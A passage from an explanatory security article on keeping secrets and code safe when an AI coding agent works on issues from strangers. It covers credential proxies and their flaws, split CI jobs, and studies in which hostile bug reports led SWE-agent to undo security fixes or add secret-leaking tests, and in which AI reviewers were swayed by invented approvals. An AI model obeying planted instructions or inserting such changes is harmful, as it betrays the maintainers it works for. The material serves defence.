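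2. The proxy intercepts the request, decrypts it and checks whether this address may receive the Anthropic key.
3. The proxy takes the real key from the operating system's password store and writes it over the placeholder.
4. The proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it to Anthropic, where it looks like any other request.
5. The reply comes back through the proxy. If the user set up the key as what Docker calls a custom secret, the proxy searches the reply for the key and masks any copy before passing the reply on.

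If the stranger's instructions make the agent send the same request to the stranger's server, the proxy should leave the placeholder as it is.

The last step is necessary because some services repeat a request's headers in an error message, which would reveal the key to the agent. Docker's filter recognises the key in its original form and in three common encodings. Docker warns that the filter can miss a key split across several fields, and that it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous connections. This is less worrying than the similar gap in Copilot's secret scanner, because the service, rather than the attacker, normally determines the format of the reply.

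For custom secrets, Docker's proxy replaces the placeholder only in the headers the user has chosen, never in the request body. Otherwise an agent could write the placeholder in a public GitHub comment, and the proxy would publish the real key.

A developer writing for DZone checked Docker's design from inside a sandbox. The agent had just made dozens of authenticated requests, but a search of its environment variables found no key.

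### Which secrets a proxy can hold

| Secret in the date-bug job | Can this kind of proxy hold it? | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Yes | Run up the team's bill |
| Repository token | Yes, if the agent reaches GitHub over HTTPS | Push changes and post comments |
| Database password | Usually not | Read or alter the data, if the job holds the password |

The database password is harder to protect because most database drivers don't use web requests, so the proxy has no header to fill in. Daytona, a company that runs sandboxes for agents, says its own proxy can protect a database password, but that proxy works on HTTPS traffic, so it would help only with a database that accepts web requests. The team could instead have the job start a temporary database filled with invented data. The agent could read that database's password, but a thief who stole it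 would reach only the invented data.

The proxy also has to run outside the job's virtual machine. Otherwise a hijacked agent could read the keys from the proxy, just as Copilot read them from neighbouring processes in Guan's attack.

### Sixteen probes of a vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of a commercial product of this kind, Corvic Security Vault. A program in the sandbox chooses a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the key to requests sent to that connector's address. The researchers ran a fixed set of checks from inside the sandbox, once with the GitHub connector and once with a connector for FRED, an economic data service.

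| Expected result | Probes |
|---|---|
| The vault adds the key only for the connector's own address | 5 |
| The environment variables contain no key | 2 |
| The usual places for key files contain none | 2 |
| Unrelated services don't receive the key | 2 |
| The program making the request can't see the key | 2 |
| The sandbox can't obtain a login from a cloud provider | 2 |
| An authorised request to GitHub works | 1 |

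All 16 probes gave the expected result. Some sent requests to echo services (websites that return whatever they receive), and no key came back. The single successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other probes.

The FRED connector was safe but didn't work. The vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED reported the key as missing. The researchers scored security separately from whether a connector worked, so this failure doesn't lower the perfect security score. It could still lead to a leak if a developer who can't get a connector to work pastes the real key into the sandbox.

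Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic, which built the vault. Their 16 hand-picked probes are too few to estimate how often it would fail. They didn't test it with a hijacked agent, with redirects, or with an approved service controlled by an attacker. The test shows that the design worked as described in one configuration, but not much about how it would withstand a determined attacker.

### Docker's and Deno's designs

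Deno, a company best known for software that runs JavaScript, sells a hosted sandbox with the same basic design.

| | Docker Sandboxes | Deno Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Where the real key is | On the developer's computer | With Deno's hosting service, outside the virtual machine |
| What the agent sees | A placeholder | A placeholder |
| Where the key can go | Addresses listed for that service | Addresses the developer lists for that key |
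| Other network traffic | Limited by a network policy | Unrestricted unless the developer sets an allowlist |
| Keys in replies | Masks custom secrets | No filter mentioned in its security documentation |

The difference in network traffic matters most for a team with private code. Deno's default stops a hijacked agent from sending the key to a stranger's server, but not from sending source code or anything else the agent can read. Deno recommends using the allowlist as well.

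Docker's weak point is that on a Linux machine without a password store, it saves keys in an ordinary file protected only by file permissions. Any program that can read the file can read the keys, although the agent can't unless somebody shares the file's folder with its virtual machine.

As far as their documentation shows, the two designs also give a key to any program in the sandbox that contacts an approved address. NVIDIA describes a stricter rule in its OpenShell sandbox, which ties each permitted destination to a particular program. In the date-bug job, this rule could let the harness contact the model provider but block a test from doing so.

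### When Docker's proxy could send keys to an attacker

A proxy concentrates the risk in one check, which compares the destination with the approved list. Docker's proxy skipped part of that check until 30 November 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, involved kits, packages that set up a sandbox for a particular agent or tool. A kit can request keys and specify which addresses should receive them. If the kit comes from another developer, Docker asks the user to approve these requests.

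SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that Docker recorded the approved addresses but didn't check them again on later runs. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, Docker checked only that the user had once approved the service, such as Anthropic. An attacker who could publish a malicious update to the kit could therefore change the address to their own server, and Docker's proxy would send the real key there without asking the user.

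The virtual machine worked, and the key never entered the sandbox. The agent saw only a placeholder, but the trusted proxy sent the real key to the attacker. Cursor's saved approvals had a similar weakness.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic key, according to PCQuest. It affected 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Endor Labs rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10. No widespread theft has been confirmed, but victims might not have noticed a theft, because Docker's log recorded an ordinary allowed connection with no mention of the key.

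Docker's fix, in version 0.55.0, enforces the approved addresses separately for API keys and for OAuth tokens, which a service issues when a user signs in. Docker now treats an approval that lists no addresses as missing.

To exploit this flaw, an attacker had to control a kit that the team already used, so the stranger with the date bug couldn't have done it by posting an issue. This kind of attack is a supply chain attack, like the one on Nx. A team can reduce the risk by using few outside kits and reading their updates before installing them.

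### Smaller gaps in the same proxy

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two more flaws in the proxy, both from October 2026. In one, two parts of the software compared server names by different rules, so a program in the sandbox could receive a user's real login tokens without the usual masking. In the other, a program could add a credential of its own beside the one the proxy inserted. Some services might then have treated the request as coming from the attacker's account, which would have exposed any data in it to the attacker. A proxy therefore has to remove credentials it doesn't recognise as well as add the right one.

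Keys can also bypass the proxy and reach the sandbox. Docker (2026) introduced SSH connections to its sandboxes on 24 July, and these connections copied environment variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` from the developer's computer into the sandbox. Docker turned this copying off by default five days later.

Until November, Docker could also fill in a custom secret that had no destination listed. Docker ended this in version 0.51.0, so users now have to list the destination addresses for such secrets (Docker, 2026). According to Daytona's documentation, its proxy still limits a secret to particular addresses only if the user sets an allowlist for it.

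### Daytona's exposed login

Daytona had a different problem in April 2026. When a customer connected to a sandbox with Daytona's command-line tool or programming library, the request carried the customer's own API key into the sandbox, where a process kept it in memory.

Reading another process's memory normally requires administrator rights. But Daytona had chosen, for convenience, to let any user in its standard sandbox run commands as an administrator without a password. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) explains that anyone who could run commands in the sandbox could therefore read the key and act as the customer, with access to the organisation's other sandboxes and their files.

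A researcher reported the flaw on 9 April at 16:00 UTC, and Daytona had fixed it everywhere by 20:44. Its proxy now removes the key before the request reaches the sandbox. The flaw never exposed customers who had built their own sandboxes without administrator rights.

Daytona found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but it acknowledged that a thief's requests would have looked the same as the customer's in its logs. It told affected customers to replace their keys. Giving each job its own key would make such logs more useful, because a request made with that key when the job wasn't running would stand out.

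### What a hijacked agent can do without the key

A proxy prevents theft of the key but doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access the key provides. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* says that once users store a GitHub token with the proxy, the agent can open pull requests and issues and post comments as it would from their own computer. An agent following a stranger's instructions can do the same, because the proxy adds the token based on where a request is going, not whether it is harmful.

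This is the confused deputy again, and it is why a separate proxy didn't prevent the GitLost attack.

Kenney and colleagues gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, before and after adding a vault. The score for keys pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, but the score for keys with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because a vault doesn't change what a key is allowed to do.

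The proxy still limits what an attacker can do. Unlike a thief with a copied key, a hijacked agent can use the key only through the proxy, at approved addresses, while its job is running. How much damage it can do in that time depends on what the key permits.

### Narrower keys

Docker suggests giving the proxy the token that GitHub's command-line tool already uses on the developer's computer. This is convenient, but that token may give access to every repository the developer can change. The date-bug job's own token is much safer because it gives access to only one repository.

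For its own service, LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, lets code in its sandbox either inherit all the permissions the caller can delegate or receive only those on an explicit list.

An experiment at Stony Brook University suggests that thieves notice a key's permissions. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis hid working keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 decoy Docker images, which are packaged copies of software, and published them. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that thieves emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but that nobody used the restricted ones to run a model.

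The team can't restrict its model key as tightly, because the agent has to run a model. A spending limit would be more useful. In the experiment, each theft could cost no more than the account's balance.

Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing. An agent that only needs to read the code and the issue can use a read-only token. If the stranger's text hijacks it, the agent lacks permission to push changes, and a person or another system has to make them.

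### Keys that expire with the job

If a team replaces a key every 90 days and the key leaks at a random time, it will work for another 45 days on average. A thief can use a token that expires with a ten-minute job for at most ten minutes. Of the three secrets in the date-bug job, only the repository token already expires with the job.

Some services can issue short-lived tokens for individual jobs. GitHub gives the job a signed statement naming its repository and workflow, and the service exchanges this for a temporary token, so the team doesn't need to store a permanent password in GitHub. Docker added this sign-in method for GitHub workflows in July 2026. A hijacked agent could also request a token if its job has permission to, so the team should give that permission only to the job that needs it.

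Docker's proxy fetches the GitHub token again every 55 minutes by default, so it picks up a replacement if there is one. This doesn't shorten the old token's lifetime, and that token still works until it expires or its owner revokes it.

Even ten minutes can be long enough for an attack. In the first round of the Stony Brook experiment, bots had used half of the Amazon keys within 51 seconds of publication and 93% within five minutes. The fastest took less than eight seconds. Those keys were in public Docker images, which bots watch closely, and the timing could differ for a key in a GitHub comment. A maintainer who sees a leak and revokes the key at once may still be too late to prevent its first use.

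### Replacing a leaked key

An intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026 was almost as fast. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, an article by the secret-scanning company GitGuardian in Help Net Security, describes how an attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub and found a password that an application used to log in to Microsoft's cloud. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store secrets. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds.

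The five minutes are counted from the start of the search, so the password may have been public for much longer. The case supports two precautions. Automatic revocation can shorten the time a new leak is usable, and regular replacement, known as rotation, disables keys that leaked long ago without anyone noticing. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The company sells tools for finding such secrets, but the test is simple.

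Deleting a leaked key from a project doesn't disable it, and the key can still be read because Git keeps earlier versions of every file. GitGuardian gave an AI agent a simulated repository with nine planted credentials, and the agent found eight in every run in which it investigated. One of the eight was an Amazon key that somebody had removed in the next commit.

The team should therefore revoke a leaked key first, then clean up the files. It should also test that the old key no longer works, because Cline deleted the wrong token and a thief used the one that was still valid. It should then look for any other access the thief created. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* describes a November 2026 campaign in which an attacker stole over 50,000 secrets from servers and added an SSH key to keep access to them.

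### Separate jobs for separate secrets

The most dependable way to keep a secret from an agent that reads text from strangers is to leave the secret out of the agent's job. The team with the date bug could split its workflow in two.

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions: {}              # no rights unless a job lists them

jobs:
  fix:                       # the agent reads the issue here
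    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
    # model key in a proxy outside the agent's machine
    # result: a file containing the proposed change

  propose:                   # no agent here
    needs: fix
    permissions:
      contents: write
      pull-requests: write
    # opens a pull request with the proposed change
```

GitHub gives each job its own token, so the agent in `fix` can't push. The token in `propose` can push, but that job runs no language model. An ordinary script copies the change into a pull request, and the script can't follow instructions in the stranger's text.

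The separation fails if `propose` runs anything the agent wrote. It shouldn't run the project's tests or install its packages, because either could run malicious code while the job holds a write token. The jobs also shouldn't share a cache, as Cline's jobs did.

The same problem affects the database tests. Moving them to a later job keeps the password away from the agent, but the tests still run the agent's code, which could read the password and send it out. The team should run these tests only after a maintainer has reviewed the change, or use the temporary database with invented data.

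With this arrangement, the stranger can't steal the database password or the write token through the agent, even if the agent follows every planted instruction. A hijacked agent could still waste money on model queries or put a backdoor in the proposed change, which `propose` would turn into a normal-looking pull request.

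## What stops a backdoor when the agent must be allowed to write code?

The two-job workflow protects the team's secrets, but no rule can stop the agent from writing a backdoor into its proposed fix without also blocking the fix. Rules can limit which files the agent changes and what its code can do before somebody approves it, but a reviewer has to judge whether an edit to the date-handling code itself is safe.

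### Files that a bug fix shouldn't touch

Fixing a date bug shouldn't require changes to the files that control logins, automated jobs or the agent itself. A rule based only on file location can block such changes, no matter how convincingly an attacker justifies them.

| Protected files | What an attacker could gain by changing them | What the rule prevents in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shell start-up files and SSH keys | Lasting access to the machine | Little in the job, whose machine soon disappears, but a lot on a maintainer's laptop |
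| CI workflow definitions | A later job that runs the attacker's commands with the project's secrets | A "fix" that gives the agent's job the write token next time |
| Editor settings and hooks | Commands that run outside the sandbox when somebody opens the project or records a change | An attack on the maintainer who downloads the branch to try it |
| AGENTS.md and other rule files | Influence over everything the agent writes later | One bad issue affecting every later fix |

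Since version 2.1.160, Claude Code has asked the user before writing to some of these files: shell start-up files, Git's configuration and the settings of several build tools. It asks even in the mode that accepts other edits automatically. The only exception is the mode that bypasses permission checks (Anthropic, 2026).

In the date-bug job, nobody is there to answer such a question, so the team would put the check in `propose`. Before opening a pull request, the script could compare the changed files with the protected list and stop if any match. The team should apply the same check to changes that people submit, because in Ghostcommit the attacker's pull request added the malicious AGENTS.md file and got past the AI reviewers.

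Dependency lists are harder to protect because some fixes need a new package. The script could at least check that every download address in the lock file belongs to the package registry the project uses. That would have caught the doctored package in Trail of Bits' translation request, though it wouldn't catch a malicious package in the registry itself.

### Who may merge and release

The write token in `propose` allows direct changes to the main branch unless the team protects that branch in GitHub's settings. With protection on, the agent's work can reach the main branch only through a pull request that somebody has approved.

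The approver should be someone other than the person who asked for the change. Otherwise a dishonest colleague, or a thief using a colleague's account, could ask the agent for a backdoor and approve the result. The team also has to ensure that approvals from the agent or other automated accounts don't count. In the date-bug project, this means a maintainer always sees the fix before it becomes part of the program.

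Publishing a release should require a separate permission that the agent lacks. A merged backdoor usually does no harm until users receive it, so the time between merging and release gives the team another chance to find it. Some projects have no such delay. Red Hat (2026) warns that if other projects use a workflow component directly from its main branch, each of their CI jobs runs whatever code is on that branch, often with access to write tokens or cloud secrets.

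The team should run all tests of the agent's branch, not just the database tests, on a machine without secrets, because tests usually run before anyone reviews the change.

Many developers have adopted only some of these limits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 53% said they restricted what agents could access and 50% said they required extra human review for high-risk changes.

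### Fifty-one hostile bug reports

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested whether ordinary checks would catch harmful patches. DevStral, an open model that runs on a home computer's graphics card, wrote 51 hostile bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects, including Django and Flask. SWE-agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, then worked on each report.

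SWE-agent wrote a patch for every report, and two security experts judged that 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

| What the report asked for | Reports | Harmful patches | Best filter flagged the report | Copilot's review flagged the patch | Patch failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
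| Add tests that leak secrets or run an attacker's commands | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Make pointless changes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 30 | 12 |

Pointless changes and unrelated tasks waste time and money but don't open a security hole, so 33 of the 46 patches were dangerous.

The reports that led agents to undo security fixes were written like complaints from an annoyed developer that a recent fix had broken something. In one case, SWE-agent removed a check that Django had added to its function for stripping HTML tags. The projects' tests caught half of these patches, presumably because developers often add a test along with a security fix. A team could catch more of them by having a script compare each patch with past security fixes and send any reversal to a maintainer.

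All ten patches with malicious tests passed the project's own tests. If the team had tested the branch in an environment without secrets, these patches could not have stolen any, even if no one noticed them.

The best filter was OpenAI's o4-mini with a short instruction to report anything suspicious. Ready-made filters for harmful or manipulative text did much worse. Meta's PromptGuard models flagged three reports, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five and Meta's LlamaGuard flagged none.

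On 100 real issue reports from one of the projects, o4-mini raised three false alarms and GPT-4.1-mini raised 34. Even o4-mini's rate could be a nuisance, because most reports are honest. If one report in a hundred were hostile, o4-mini would give about five correct warnings and 30 false ones per thousand reports.

CodeQL, which scans code for known kinds of weakness, flagged nothing after the patch. Copilot made a security comment on 30 patches, but a person would still have had to find and interpret it. Only one comment was in the main part of the review, and Copilot hid a comment on 17 patches because it had low confidence in it. The researchers didn't measure how often Copilot makes similar comments on honest patches.

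Together, o4-mini and Copilot flagged 35 of the 51 attacks. Adding all the other filters raised the total to 37. Attackers can also afford to keep trying, because each report cost about $0.0003 to write. SWE-agent's responses cost $0.87 per report on average.

An experienced developer and a security specialist read all the reports and thought a careful person could stop most of these attacks. A request to send every environment variable to an outside server should alarm anyone who knows about security. They found the pointless changes and the undone security fixes harder to recognise. But they presumably knew the reports were hostile, so we can't infer from their opinion how many a busy maintainer would catch.

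### How well AI reviewers find planted flaws

Newer AI reviewers find many more planted flaws, at least when they know what kind to look for. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers had AI agents hide 1,088 exploitable memory errors in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Three reviewing agents tried to find and repair each error, and the researchers then ran the attacker's exploit again. Claude Code stopped 85% of the attacks when running Sonnet 5 and 88% when running Opus 4.8, and Codex running GPT-6-Sol stopped 91%.

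| Where the attacker hid the flaw | Attacks | Sonnet 5 missed | Opus 4.8 missed | GPT-6-Sol missed | All three missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a single fix or feature | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 attacks |
| In an imitation of the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 attacks |
| Across a long series of real changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 attacks |

The date bug most resembles the single fixes, where the reviewers missed almost nothing. But memory errors cause crashes that a reviewer can provoke by running the code, while a helper function that runs an attacker's commands doesn't crash. A stranger who already knows how to fix the date bug could also suggest an incomplete version of the real fix, and the reviewers found incomplete fixes much harder to catch.

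Yang and colleagues counted an attack as missed if the reviewer rejected the change but repaired the wrong code. GPT-6-Sol did this 79 times and left the code unchanged only 21 times. With this reviewer, a team that discarded every rejected change would have let through at most about 2% of the attacks. It would also have lost any legitimate changes that GPT-6-Sol rejected, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many.

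Reviewers that tested the code with their own inputs caught more attacks. Sonnet 5 wrote no such input for 60% of the attacks it missed, compared with 27% of those it caught. Running the project's existing tests didn't help and may have given reviewers false confidence. In one case, Sonnet 5 approved a flawed change after all 22 tests passed, without opening the edited commits.

A second reviewer model from another company should also help, since GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. The two Claude models mostly missed the same imitation fixes, so pairing them would add less protection against those attacks.

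A reviewer can also block a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, on 31 dangerous pull requests. It blocked 24 of them but named the actual flaw in only 16. When CodeRabbit names the wrong problem, an author who fixes only that problem leaves the actual flaw in the code.

CodeRabbit did worst on missing checks, such as checking that a user owns the data they request. It blocked 9 of 14 such pull requests and identified the missing check in only three. A missing check leaves no line of code to object to, so a reviewer has to know from the rest of the project that it should be there.

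Chen and colleagues also measured false alarms, though on small samples. CodeRabbit blocked none of six safe pull requests, but a tool that wrongly blocks a quarter of safe pull requests would still have about an 18% chance of blocking none of six. The researchers' own reviewer, PRGuard, blocked 43 of 63 dangerous pull requests and 5 of 50 safe ones when it used GPT-5.5. It blocked 49 of the dangerous ones and 4 of the safe ones when it used DeepSeek v4-pro.

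The attack that asks for an extra helper function is even harder to detect. Trad and colleagues gave AI judges the bug report, the agent's patch and the results of automatic scanners. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly classified 98.1% of cases on their version of the 2025 attacks but only 75.8% on their new attacks. A detector that does well on known attacks can therefore do much worse on new ones.

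In a review of 600 attacks that the judges had missed, the judge had misclassified the harmful code as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature in 359 cases. In another 161, it did not flag the code because there was no explicit statement of bad intent, which a sensible attacker would not provide.

### When the description persuades the reviewer

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) showed how much a pull request's description can affect an AI reviewer's verdict. They reversed real security fixes and submitted the same code with up to 15 descriptions, such as one claiming that the change was a routine clean-up or that a senior colleague had already approved it. Eight AI models reviewed about 1,000 of the harder cases.

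The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rejected most of the changes however they were described. Weaker models were fooled more often, especially by claims they couldn't check. Of the changes GLM-5 accepted because of an invented earlier approval, it correctly rejected over 80% when they came with other descriptions. The test included no legitimate pull requests, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

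Hiding the description from the reviewer could make the review less accurate. The judges in the study by Trad and colleagues averaged 65.9% accuracy when they could compare the patch with the bug report, and 55.4% when they couldn't. Melo and colleagues recommend listing the author's claims and checking each one against the code. In the date-bug project, the reviewer could check whether each part of the patch is needed to make dates work, and an unnecessary helper function would fail that check.

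### What human reviewers add

Direct measurements of how often people notice a planted backdoor are hard to find, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote code for security tasks, with and without Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution, even though they knew the researchers would assess security, and many didn't realise their code was insecure. Reviewing is a different task from writing, but a developer who can't see a weakness in their own code may well miss one in an agent's.

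Human reviewers also have too much to read. Monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. In the survey of developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code from agents, and 63% reviewed such code by comparing it with the requirements, the most common method. That works badly when a stranger wrote the requirements, because a patch with the helper function does exactly what the bug report asked.

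*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers. It concedes that a model may overlook the same weaknesses it tends to write, and that an attacker can put instructions for the reviewing agent in the code. Those instructions wouldn't work on a person, which is a good reason to keep one involved even if people find fewer flaws overall.

Human reviewers may be more effective if they are shown less code. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes LILY, a tool that looks for backdoors in new commits and releases and points to the suspicious lines. In tests on backdoored versions of real programs, it reduced diffs of up to two million lines to reports of 12 lines or fewer. A maintainer can examine 12 lines carefully, but this doesn't help if the tool misses the backdoor.

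### Code that the agent installs

A team that reviews everything its agent writes could still get a backdoor from the agent's plugins. Plugins are packages of extra commands, instructions or tools that run with the user's permissions. Red Hat points out that a plugin can call a script that contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin.

The usual protection is pinning. Git gives every version of a project a SHA, an identifier calculated from its contents. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records its SHA, and the agent is supposed to install only that version.

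*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned version but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the same identifier point to different code, and the agent would install that code as if it were the reviewed version.

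Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so malicious code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without them doing anything. The attacker could be the plugin's author or someone who had taken over its repository. AIR had earlier built a malicious add-on that reached more than 26,000 agents.

The vendors responded very differently, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

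| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix by the time AIR published |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product instead of fixing it |

GitHub replied that its platform doesn't allow branch names that imitate a version's identifier, which blocks the attack for plugins stored there. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Google tells Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity.

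AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the agent itself fetches the code. AIR sells a competing marketplace, but the argument holds, and Anthropic and OpenAI both made their fixes in their agents. For the date-bug job, the simplest protection is to install no plugins. If the team needs a plugin, it could keep a reviewed copy in its own repository and turn off automatic updates.

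A working pin only guarantees that the agent runs the version somebody reviewed. It doesn't help if the reviewer missed a backdoor in that version.

### Backdoors that would still get through

None of these measures would reliably catch a small weakness in ordinary application code that has a plausible purpose and passes the tests. For example, the date fix might leave out a check that matters only in combination with another part of the program. The patch would touch no protected file and install nothing, and the approver would see that it fixes the bug.

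An attacker can make a weakness harder to notice by spreading it over several changes that are each harmless alone. In one CyberDual attack on an image library, one change tied a safety limit to the size of a table, and a later change set the limit back to a larger number. Together, the changes let the program read past the end of the table, and none of the three reviewers stopped the exploit from working.

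Approval rules also fail when the project trusts the attacker. In 2024, a contributor who had done honest work for years put a backdoor into xz Utils, a set of compression tools used throughout Linux. The backdoor reached test versions of major Linux systems before an engineer found it by chance while investigating slow logins.

Some backdoors will get through, so the team also needs to be able to trace them. Przymus and colleagues recommend recording which issue and which agent produced each patch, and the results of every check. Only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited what their agents did. Without these records, a team that discovers one backdoor may have no quick way to find other changes prompted by the same stranger's reports.
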